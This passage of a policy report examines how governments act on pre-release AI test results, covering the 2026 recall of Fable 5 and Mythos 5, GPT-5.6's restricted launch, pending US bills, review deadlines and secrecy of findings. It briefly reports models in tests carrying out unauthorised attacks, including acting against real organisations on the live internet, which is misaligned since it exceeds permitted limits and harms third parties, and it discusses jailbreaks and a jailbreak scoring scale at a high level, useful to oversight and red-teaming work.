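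| Response | Legal power it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | None | Most tested models, as far as the public record shows |
| Advise the developer | None beyond the developer's consent to the tests | UK AISI's attacks on ChatGPT Agent, 2025 |
| Strengthen public defences | Authority over the systems at risk; otherwise only persuasion | The NSA's call to upgrade encryption, December 2026 |
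| Ask for a staged release | None | GPT-5.6, June 2026 |
| Impose conditions | A statute, a licence or a contract | The terms on which Fable 5 returned, June 2026 |
| Block a release or recall a model | A statute | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |

How far a government can strengthen defences depends on who owns the systems at risk. The NSA can issue binding instructions for military and intelligence networks, and CISA can order civilian federal agencies to fix a flaw by a set date. Neither agency can give such an order to a private hospital or a local water company, so the government mostly has to warn and persuade them.

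A government needs legal authority to block a model's release or set conditions on it, and testing institutes lack that authority. In the EU, the Commission has had it since August 2026. No American or British statute grants it specifically for AI models, so American officials have used powers that Congress created for other purposes.

A government needs stronger evidence to justify a more costly response. In the invented example used earlier, preparing for a dangerous model costs 2 and halves a loss of 100, so preparation is worthwhile once the chance that the model is dangerous passes 4 percent. Delay costs 8 and prevents the whole loss, so it is better than preparation only when that chance is above 12 percent. If delay cost 30, the threshold would be 56 percent. A result too weak to justify delaying a model can therefore still justify telling hospitals to patch their servers.

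### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 had been through the kind of government testing that supporters of sharing recommend. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

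On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent a letter barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and one of its main cloud providers.

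The administration and Anthropic disagree about how serious the finding was. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's stronger model (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon and concluded that it showed nothing unique to Mythos 5. The company said that weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that all eight it tried could reproduce the one attack demonstration.

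They also disagree about how the company behaved. A senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" and said it had not taken requests to fix the problem seriously enough. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Outsiders can't settle this because both accounts come from unnamed people with an interest in the answer.

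The published evidence on severity favours Anthropic. The company named the models it compared, and it says CAISI found even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong. But both the comparison and the account of CAISI's opinion come from Anthropic, and the government has not published the report that alarmed it.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so restoring it first makes sense only if officials were relying on who the users were. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter seen by Reuters (*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*) that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols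 and releases for these and future models. He also said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, although the order of 2 June had disclaimed any power to require such approval.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. If officials were right about the danger, that was a real gain. If Anthropic was right, customers lost the model for 19 days and got back a more restrictive one, all to close a gap that let through little of value to an attacker.

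### Why testing did not prevent the recall

Anthropic and the government had worked together for months without settling which weaknesses would justify pulling a model. Anthropic had warned at launch that people would probably find narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one behaviour and little else. The testers had looked hardest for universal jailbreaks. When a narrow one appeared (officials considered it broad), the two sides had no common scale for rating it.

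Anthropic has since proposed a scale for jailbreaks, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four questions: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's account, the June finding would score low on the first question. With the scale, the two sides would still have disagreed, but they could have argued about that score and tested it by running the same task on other models, as Anthropic did after the recall.

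Export law was also a poor fit. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of technology with military uses. Under export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, which is why the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. But a ban on foreigners would not stop American criminals. The order worked as a recall only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. A company that could check nationality could have kept the model available to all Americans.

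The same act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual duties to consult the public and from ordinary court review. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) objects that the government seemed to have been caught by surprise and to have improvised with powers not designed for AI, giving the company no due process. It takes no side on whether the order was wise. For supporters of sharing results before release, the surprise is the more troubling problem, because the government had tested the safeguards.

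### GPT-5.6 and its twenty customers

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its release, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. The White House offices responsible for cyber policy and for science and technology asked the company to start with a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. On Wednesday 24 June, Lutnick told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that every relevant part of the government should have tested and approved it. OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies that Friday.

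A source told Axios that the government believed GPT-5.6 had abilities like those of Mythos and wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate. OpenAI thought the danger was smaller. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks. In tests on Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI also conceded that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model, and gave that as a reason for a phased release.

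OpenAI had expected to stagger the launch, but not to have officials approve customers one by one. Altman said extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." OpenAI said in its announcement only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, whereas Axios reports that the government approved it. The difference matters legally, because if officials could strike a name from the list, they were licensing customers without a statute.

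Early sharing let officials raise their concern before anyone depended on the model, so OpenAI could limit the launch and avoid cutting off existing users, which Anthropic had to do. The restricted period lasted 13 days. But a month of previews ended in negotiations two days before launch, because the agencies had not yet written the framework that the June order called for and OpenAI could not know in advance what would satisfy them.

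### The encryption findings of December

In December the government strengthened defences and did not intervene in model releases. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) links the NSA's call for an immediate encryption upgrade to weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI had found with unreleased models and reported to the government first. Neither the companies nor the agencies named the affected algorithms.

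This went more smoothly than June because the remedy already existed in newer encryption standards. The operators of vulnerable networks had to adopt it, so officials did not have to ask a company to give up sales. Sharing the results gave them time, though nobody knows how much. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third may well do the same, and it might not want to tell the US government.

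The findings also came before any release, so a duty that began at launch would not have covered them. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill from Republican representative Nathaniel Moran, comes closer to covering them. It would give developers of models designated by the Commerce Department seven days to report dangerous activity after discovering it, and reportable items include abilities that could enable attacks on critical infrastructure, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

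### The bills before Congress

Congress had passed no law on frontier models by 5 December 2026. Four bills would go furthest in defining how officials may use a test result.

| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | Who examines the model | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced 23 July; sponsor revising it | Private verifiers licensed by the government | Emergency orders to suspend or restrict |
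| MONITOR Act | Introduced 3 December | Independent verifiers | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline published 19 November; discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary can block |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced 10 November; before two House committees | The NSA | Developer must generally carry out NSA recommendations; release allowed if the review is late |

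The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is the most precise about emergencies. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the Commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day.

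The act would not necessarily have ended the June recall of Fable 5 any sooner, since a provisional order can last 45 days, but it would have forced the government to put its reasons in writing and defend them. The bill's test is a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon report falls far short of that. By the officials' account, giving the public the full abilities of Mythos 5 might meet it. A hearing would have had to decide between these accounts.

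The act would also make these orders the only way federal officials could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would only partly prevent a repeat of June, because an administration could still try export controls if it gave a different reason, such as espionage.

The July bill has weaknesses that affect how test results could be used. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that only verifiers working for the largest developers, roughly five companies, would have to refer an imminent danger to the secretary, within 72 hours. Smaller developers' reports would go to an official with no duty to pass them on, no power to demand documents and no budget. Trahan has since outlined a revised version that would preserve stricter state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that the new text had not appeared,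 and Obernolte had not formally joined the revised version by 4 December.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That is a fair description of what it did in June, though a statute would at least make the requirement public.

Hashim and colleagues compare three bills, leaving out the American AI Security Act, and rate the SAFE AI Act the strongest. The bill, from two Democrats and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, would have government evaluators test models before internal use, which release-based rules don't cover, as well as before release. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. The Commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other provisions would take effect only after 18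 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, evaluators might not be in place until the summer of 2028.

The American AI Security Act, a bill from Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, would generally require AI developers to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model. Developers would have to give the agency access to the model before its first release and again after substantial changes, along with information on training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days to examine cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers and could extend the review by another 30, MeriTalk reports. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

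Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face hack that prompted it, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and systems not offered to others, according to Broadband Breakfast. A 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, summarised in Legisletter's *S. 2938*, would bar anyone from deploying a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations unless they took part in a federal testing programme. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that three senators were negotiating a power to block unsafe models, with a right of challenge in federal court, but that no text was public.

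Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Hearings are therefore likely, but a law is much less certain. AP reports in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that President Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. If he vetoed a bill that every Democrat supported, overriding the veto would take the votes of about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

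### When the deadline passes

A rule that gives officials 30 or 60 days to review a model must also specify whether the developer may go ahead or must keep waiting if the review is unfinished by the deadline, and American drug law has tried both approaches.

From 1938, a company that wanted to sell a new drug had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that it was safe. If the agency did not object within 60 days, a period it could extend to 180, the company could start selling. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the evidence unconvincing, but if she did nothing, Merrell could start selling the drug. She repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the review period each time, until doctors in Europe linked the drug to severe birth defects.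 Merrell withdrew the application in March 1962.

The episode persuaded Congress to pass amendments in October 1962 that bar any new drug from sale until the FDA approves it. The maker must show that the drug is effective as well as safe. If the FDA misses a deadline, the drug now has to wait. By the late 1980s reviews often took more than two years, so in 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In return, the FDA agreed to target dates for completing reviews.

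Thalidomide also did harm in the United States, though it was never approved there. While Kelsey was asking questions, Merrell gave tablets to more than a thousand doctors for what it called trials, which did not need FDA clearance at the time. An AI rule that covered public launches but not partner previews would leave a similar gap, because a model could do harm in previews before the government had seen its evaluation results.

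Merger law keeps the older default, under which a deal can go ahead if the authorities do nothing, but it protects better against delay by the companies. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. The authorities can demand more documents, as they do in about 2 percent of cases, and the final 30-day wait then normally starts only when both companies have substantially complied. To stop the merger, the government has to persuade a court. It can also sue after the waiting period has expired.

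Like merger law, the American AI Security Act has two periods and treats silence as permission. OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, published in June, has the same default. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, observes that under OpenAI's plan the government's evaluator cannot block a release even if it finishes in time, so the requirement has force only if the agency can meet its deadlines. Anthropic's rival plan, which Khan likens to aircraft certification, would let the government block or reverse releases that fail.

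Suppose, for illustration, that developers submit three models a month and the reviewing agency can finish two reviews. If models may be released at the deadline even when their reviews are unfinished, 12 models a year reach the public without a complete review. If they must wait, the queue grows by one model a month, and after a year a newly submitted model waits about six months for its turn. The first rule puts the risk on the public, while the second puts the cost of delay on developers and their customers.

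If a release can go ahead when the government's review is late, the developer has a reason to hand over documents slowly, so starting the clock only when the file is complete matters as much as the number of days allowed. If an agency's silence blocks the release, the agency has a reason to delay, because the public tends to blame officials for a disaster they allowed and seldom notices a useful product they held up.

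The default when officials miss the review deadline could depend on whether the release can be reversed. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, officials who finish late can still order changes, much as competition authorities can still challenge a completed merger. Letting such a model go ahead at the deadline is tolerable if officials have the power to recall it. Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, so that kind of release should wait for an answer. This would put developers of open models at a disadvantage, and they would have some grounds to object, since they would be delayed because of how they publish, whether or not their models were dangerous.

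### Objections to these powers

Critics of government discretion have a strong example from June, when the White House acted against two companies within two weeks under criteria it had not published, leaving them to guess what would satisfy it. Anthropic, the company that suffered most, still wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, through a statutory process "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A sceptic may reply that large companies can afford requirements that would keep smaller rivals out. Khan similarly argues that the evaluations and audits in OpenAI's plan would act as a toll on any start-up reaching the frontier. This concern supports setting the threshold high and having the government pay for its own tests. It does little to defend the June arrangement, under which a small company could have faced the same unwritten demands with fewer lawyers.

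Officials know things that bear on who should get a powerful model first, such as which utilities a rival state is probing. But when they approve individual firms, they also give those firms a commercial advantage, and outsiders can't tell whether the reason was security or favour. Restoring access to Mythos 5 for American organisations first also left foreign operators of the same vulnerable software waiting. The government could instead publish the categories it wants served early, such as power grids and hospitals, and let the developer pick the companies. Officials could then use classified knowledge about a particular firm only by vetoing it and giving the reason in confidence.

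Delay is the best-supported objection, because the losses are certain while the harm avoided is a guess. Defenders lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days, and users who returned found more of their ordinary work blocked. But a delay of a couple of weeks is short compared with the four to seven months by which downloadable Chinese models have recently trailed closed ones on cyber tests. Delay becomes a serious problem if reviews queue up or companies start to plan for unpredictable interruptions.

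That gap also limits what any American power to block can achieve. By Anthropic's account, one of the eight models that reproduced the June demonstration was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which usually publishes its models' weights. An order against Fable 5 could not take that ability away from someone who had already downloaded Kimi. Gottheimer has a separate bill that would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices and bar agencies from buying software that relies on them, but it would not stop anyone else from using them. Where the weights are already public, officials can still use a worrying test result to learn which attacks to expect and work on patching, which is also the best use of the months they gain by holding back a closed model.

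## Who may see the results

Officials who learn that a model can carry out a new attack can only get vulnerable systems patched by telling the people who run them, and each person they tell might pass the finding on. They also have to decide what to tell the public, other governments, legislators and the developer.

### Four reasons for secrecy

A government might keep a result secret because it would help an attacker, reveal a company's trade secrets, let developers train their models to pass the test, or embarrass someone. These reasons apply to different parts of a report. The transcript of a successful break-in would help an attacker, the training details would help a competitor, and the test questions would help a developer who wants a flattering score. Reporting only that a model took over a test network in 3 of 10 attempts would help them little.

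| Does it justify withholding from... | The public | Other governments | Legislators | The developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps an attacker | Yes, the method | Rivals, yes; allies with the same weak systems, seldom | Not in closed session | Only secret attack methods |
| Reveals trade secrets | Yes, the secret part | Yes, unless they accept confidentiality terms | Not in closed session | Only rivals' secrets |
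| Lets developers train to the test | Yes, the questions | Only if they might pass the questions on | No | Yes, the questions but not the score |
| Embarrasses someone | No | No | No | No |

A developer that learns only that its model failed cannot fix the fault or dispute the result. Officials can show the developer a few of the questions the model failed, then stop using them in the test. Members of Congress can see classified material by virtue of their office, so a hearing that would reveal a secret attack method should be closed to the public rather than cancelled.

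Where testing is voluntary, a company may stop inviting testers who publish unflattering results, and the government would then know less. This is a better reason for withholding results than the company's embarrassment. It supports letting the company reply first and perhaps a short delay, but it would justify permanent silence only if companies really did withdraw. There is little evidence that they would. OpenAI, for example, included UK AISI's first findings about GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks in its own system card.

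### The unpublished American framework

The June order classifies the cyber benchmark and the threshold for a covered model, but not the voluntary framework that tells companies how the review works. Many observers therefore expected to read the framework in August. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the framework being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

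Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended the briefings. They told Axios that a covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art abilities that poses national security risks, and that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or the risks. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. The framework leaves out open models, although nobody can undo their release. That exclusion is a policy choice, and announcing it seems unlikely to help an attacker.

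Even the companies have to rely largely on memory for what the final document says. They sent back changes to a draft, but the White House did not let them scan or photograph the final version at the August meeting, Axios reported.

The non-profit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, and sued on 1 September. In mid-September the White House science office produced 132 pages, nearly all redacted. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces some of the pages. On 30 October the government withheld everything else it had found, 30 records totalling 60 pages. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes the government's list of these records. One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models",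 dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order from May, which the government offered as its record of the framework's legal authority. The other 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may get early access to a model.

The government's letter gives four grounds for withholding records: national security, a 2015 law protecting shared cybersecurity information, confidential business information, and the privacy of presidential and legal advice. These grounds are strongest for the 28 messages. A spy could use a list of firms that hold a powerful hacking model to choose targets, and the government says the names come from customer lists that companies supplied in confidence.

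The case for withholding the framework itself is weaker. The national security exemption covers only properly classified documents, yet three days after the date on this one, the official quoted by Axios spoke as if it were unclassified. The official may have been speaking loosely, or someone may have classified it later. Some passages, such as those on how the government stores models, could well help someone steal them. But the letter says that officials could not reasonably separate out any part for release, which is hard to believe when the press has already reported the document's outline.

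The best-known demand for publication is the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which the Center for Democracy and Technology (a digital rights group), Americans for Responsible Innovation and 26 other organisations sent to President Trump on 9 September. The signatories range from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left. They accept that the government may need to withhold parts of the framework, but want its standards, requirements and structure made public. In *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News), Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

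The other objections are more practical. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that firms the White House did not brief may stay out of the review because they know too little about it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller developers worry customers will come to prefer models that look "government-approved". In Senator Warner's office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), five Democratic senators warn that customers may switch to Chinese models if they cannot predict when Washington will restrict American ones.

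Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a rough screen, based on computing power or ability, so developers know whether to expect a review. A company could meet or avoid a computing threshold without learning anything about the test questions, so publishing the screen would reveal little. But the screen would be cruder than the secret threshold and would catch some harmless models.

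### CAISI stops publishing

In June 2026 administration officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented the new order, according to Hindustan Times. The White House did not explain the halt, and a spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and working closely together. Some officials saw a struggle for control in which Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing.

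A pause in publishing is defensible for a few weeks while agencies decide what a new classified benchmark covers. This one has lasted much longer, although CAISI and UK AISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 in July and NIST issued CAISI's draft on uplift trials in November. The Associated Press was still reporting on 8 November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

Legislators from both parties have objected to the halt. Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI's research be published, because the research helps American companies that build models and tests (Senator Budd's office (2026)). Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked the Commerce Department in August to justify the halt, and complained that CAISI was not publishing findings on how Chinese models manipulate content (Khanna (2026)). The halt is broad enough to cover a report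 on a Chinese model that anyone can download, even though such a report contains no American company's trade secrets and its findings on censorship would not help a hacker.

The halt also means the public learns CAISI's opinions from the companies it tests. For example, CAISI has published nothing to confirm or correct Anthropic's account of CAISI's verdict on Fable 5's safeguards. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found nothing, or the companies may have left out its findings.

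In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) said that officials at the centre, by then called CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relies on two anonymous former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI. Critics fear that political staff could change or tone down findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

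Both could happen, though no one has shown that the White House altered a finding. But outsiders depend on publication to notice either one. When a testing institute publishes its own reports, a minister who wants different findings has to get its staff to sign a false report. If the findings go only to a White House office, anyone there can ignore or reword them without leaving a public trace.

### Pesticide data and promises of confidentiality

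Companies want to know whether a government can promise secrecy and later publish anyway. The leading American case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). A company that wants to sell a pesticide in the United States must give the Environmental Protection Agency its health and safety studies. Monsanto said its studies had cost more than $23 million. In 1978 Congress let the agency publish most such data and use them when judging competitors' products. Monsanto sued, arguing that the government was taking its property without the compensation the Constitution requires.

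The Supreme Court agreed that a trade secret can be property. Whether the government had taken it depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto handed over the data:

- Before October 1972 the law promised no confidentiality, so Monsanto could not reasonably have expected any, and publication took nothing from it.
- From October 1972 to September 1978 the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and barred the agency from disclosing them. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
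- After September 1978 Monsanto knew that the agency might publish the data, and chose to submit them in return for permission to sell. That was not a taking.

Even for the middle period, the Court would not stop the agency from publishing. Monsanto's remedy was to claim payment afterwards.

For AI, the terms in force when a company hands over material matter most. A statute that announced publication in advance would be fairly secure legally. A testing agreement that promises secrecy puts the government in the position it was in with pesticide data submitted between 1972 and 1978, so an administration that later wanted to publish the company's files might have to pay for them. A government that expects to publish should say so in the agreement.

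The analogy with Monsanto is weaker in two ways. Monsanto got a licence in exchange for its data, while a developer that volunteers for testing gets no new legal permission. Courts have also since limited what governments may disclose. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have led the state to publish the ingredients of cigarettes brand by brand. However, much of what a testing institute knows never belonged to the company. A score that government staff obtained with their own questions is harder to call the developer's trade secret than a file describing its training data.

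Under criminal law, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority can also go to prison for up to a year and must be removed from their job. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold commercial information that a company keeps private and gives the government under an assurance of privacy. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, this exemption has applied without proof that disclosure would do serious competitive harm.

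Newer AI laws include the exemption from the start. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports, employees' reports and summaries of internal-use risk from the state's public-records law, but the state must publish an anonymised yearly summary of incidents from 2027. A company may also redact its public safety documents, but it must describe the kind of material it removed, explain why, and keep the full text for five years. The EU's AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed confidentiality arrangements. Britain has no special rule. UK AISI is part of a government department, so the Freedom of Information Act applies, and the Act's exemption for commercial interests does not apply when the public interest in disclosure is greater.

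### What to publish

A government that wants to tell the public something about the results has roughly four options. The table shows how each would apply to a cyber finding like UK AISI's for Mythos Preview and to an invented biology finding.

| Publication rule | Cyber: the model took over a test network in 3 of 10 attempts | Biology: the model corrected novices' mistakes in a virus protocol |
|---|---|---|
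| Full report | Includes attack transcripts and the set-up that worked | Includes the corrected protocol |
| Redacted report | Score, attempts, model version, human comparison | Size of the gain, who the novices were, what the others used |
| Result without method | "Can attack small networks" | "Gives novices significant help" |
| Only the fact of a test | "The government tested this model" | The same |

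The full report is much more dangerous for biology than for cybersecurity. An attacker can't easily tell which of many laboratory protocols is correct, but he could learn this from a report that included the expert grading. A software flaw loses most of its value once the software's owners fix it, whereas a correct protocol stays correct. Officials can therefore publish a cyber method after the patch, but they may have to withhold a biological one indefinitely.

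A result given without its method tells a reader very little. "We found no dangerous ability" could describe ten failed attempts or a thousand. Outsiders need the number of attempts, the version tested and the human comparison to weigh a result, and none of these details helps a criminal. The redacted report is therefore the best default for both findings, provided that it states what kind of material was removed, as California requires of companies.

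A reasonable objection even to the redacted version is that criminals could use a high score to choose a model. This objection is strong before release, when only a few people know what the model can do, but much weaker afterward, because users find out for themselves. Officials can therefore hold the report until launch day.

Announcing only that a model was tested is a poor substitute for publishing a report, since readers may take the announcement as approval, but it would still tell Americans more than they learn now. According to CBS News, neither the government nor the companies have to disclose results or say who took part. The public knows that GPT-6 Astra went through the review because Sam Altman mentioned it. Regular notices with dates would at least show when a company had skipped the review or officials had rushed it.

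### Holding a secret review to account

If outsiders can't see the review, someone with access has to check it. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch a mistake.

Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of American agencies, could do part of this. Those at the NSA and the Commerce Department could each pull the files on ten reviews and check whether officials applied the same threshold to each company. But no inspector general covers the White House offices, so if CAISSI's findings go informally to one of those offices, the watchdogs cannot review the decisions that follow. Inspectors general are also easier to remove than intended, as President Trump showed by dismissing more than a dozen in January 2025.

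Closed hearings, by contrast, are run by committees, which the president cannot dismiss. But responsibility is divided, since the intelligence committees oversee the NSA and other committees oversee the Commerce Department. Members who hear a secret result also often can't bring in an outside expert to tell them whether ten attempts were enough. In their August letter, the senators asked for an unclassified answer with a classified annex, which is a sensible format. They also asked how officials record the changes they press companies to make to a model. Without such a record, neither an inspector nor a committee could review those changes.

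An outside panel with security clearances would supply the missing expertise. The federation proposes something close to this, with government-funded research centres as assessors. These centres do not depend on developers for money, as the federation notes, but they do depend on the defence agencies whose judgement they would be checking. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is a more independent model. Its members hold clearances, and in a 2014 report it explained an NSA surveillance programme to the public after officials agreed to declassify many of the facts. In January 2025 the president removed three of its members, which left it without a quorum.

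US merger review operates with limited public disclosure. Filings under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act are secret, but the act does not prevent disclosure to Congress. The authorities also publish yearly counts of the mergers companies notified, those that drew a demand for more documents, and those the government challenged. A similar report for AI would list the models reviewed, how many days each review took, and how often officials asked for a delay or a change.

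## Regulatory capacity

A committee that cannot tell whether ten attempts were enough is short of regulatory capacity, the means a public body needs to do its job. For AI evaluations those means are:

- skilled staff who can design a test, read a log and recognise a weak result
- money
- computing power to run models and search the records of their attempts
- secure facilities for secret documents and for models that might act outside a test
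- legal power to demand results or hold up a release
- knowledge that stays when people leave, such as test questions, software and written reasons for past decisions

Governments can eventually buy most parts of regulatory capacity, but only a legislature can grant legal power, and a new employee needs months to learn what a departing one knew. Strength in one part does not make up for weakness in another. UK AISI had plenty of skilled testers in July 2026, yet models in one of its exercises still acted against real organisations on the live internet.

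### What each arrangement needs

| Part | Reporting | Testing | Verification by an outside checker | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled staff | A few critical readers | Specialists in every risk area | A few people to vet the checkers and reread their work | Enough to decide by the deadline, plus lawyers |
| Computing power | Little | A lot, unless the developer supplies it | Some, for spot checks | Depends on who produces the evidence |
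| Secure facilities | Storage for reports | Sealed test networks, sometimes classified rooms | Storage for findings | Depends on who produces the evidence |
| Legal power | Only to compel reports | Only if developers refuse access | To license checkers and reject their work | Essential |
| Lasting knowledge | Earlier reports for comparison | Test questions and software | Standards for checkers | Records of past decisions |

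A hypothetical example shows how much more staff time testing takes than reviewing reports. Suppose developers release 30 powerful models a year. If three people need three weeks to read a report and question the company, 30 reports take 270 weeks of work, or about six full-time staff. If a test takes ten people six weeks, including preparation and writing up, 30 tests take 1,800 weeks, or about 41 staff. Even 41 would be too few in a busy month, because developers don't space their releases evenly. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 followed 17 days later.

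A shortage of staff can also reduce an approval requirement to a disclosure requirement in practice, at least for some models. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer could release its model if the NSA missed the review deadline. If the NSA had too few reviewers, developers could release some models without its approval, and for those models the NSA would have only the documents that developers had sent.

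### Budgets, staff and models tested

| | CAISSI (United States) | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly money | $10 million from Congress; about $15 million in 2026 with a loan | £66 million (about $89 million) | No current figure; started with €46.5 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | About 250 in August 2025, some 90 of them technical; more than 100 technical staff since | 145 in July 2026, 38 of them in the AI safety unit |
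| Testing so far | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | More than 30 models by December 2025 | No published count |
| Power to demand access | None | None | Since August 2026 |

Congress has given the American institute $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that this is about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times as much money as the American one, which fits an American total of about $15 million for 2026. That total includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising government computing. Because the loan is temporary, the eight-to-one ratio better reflects what Congress has committed.

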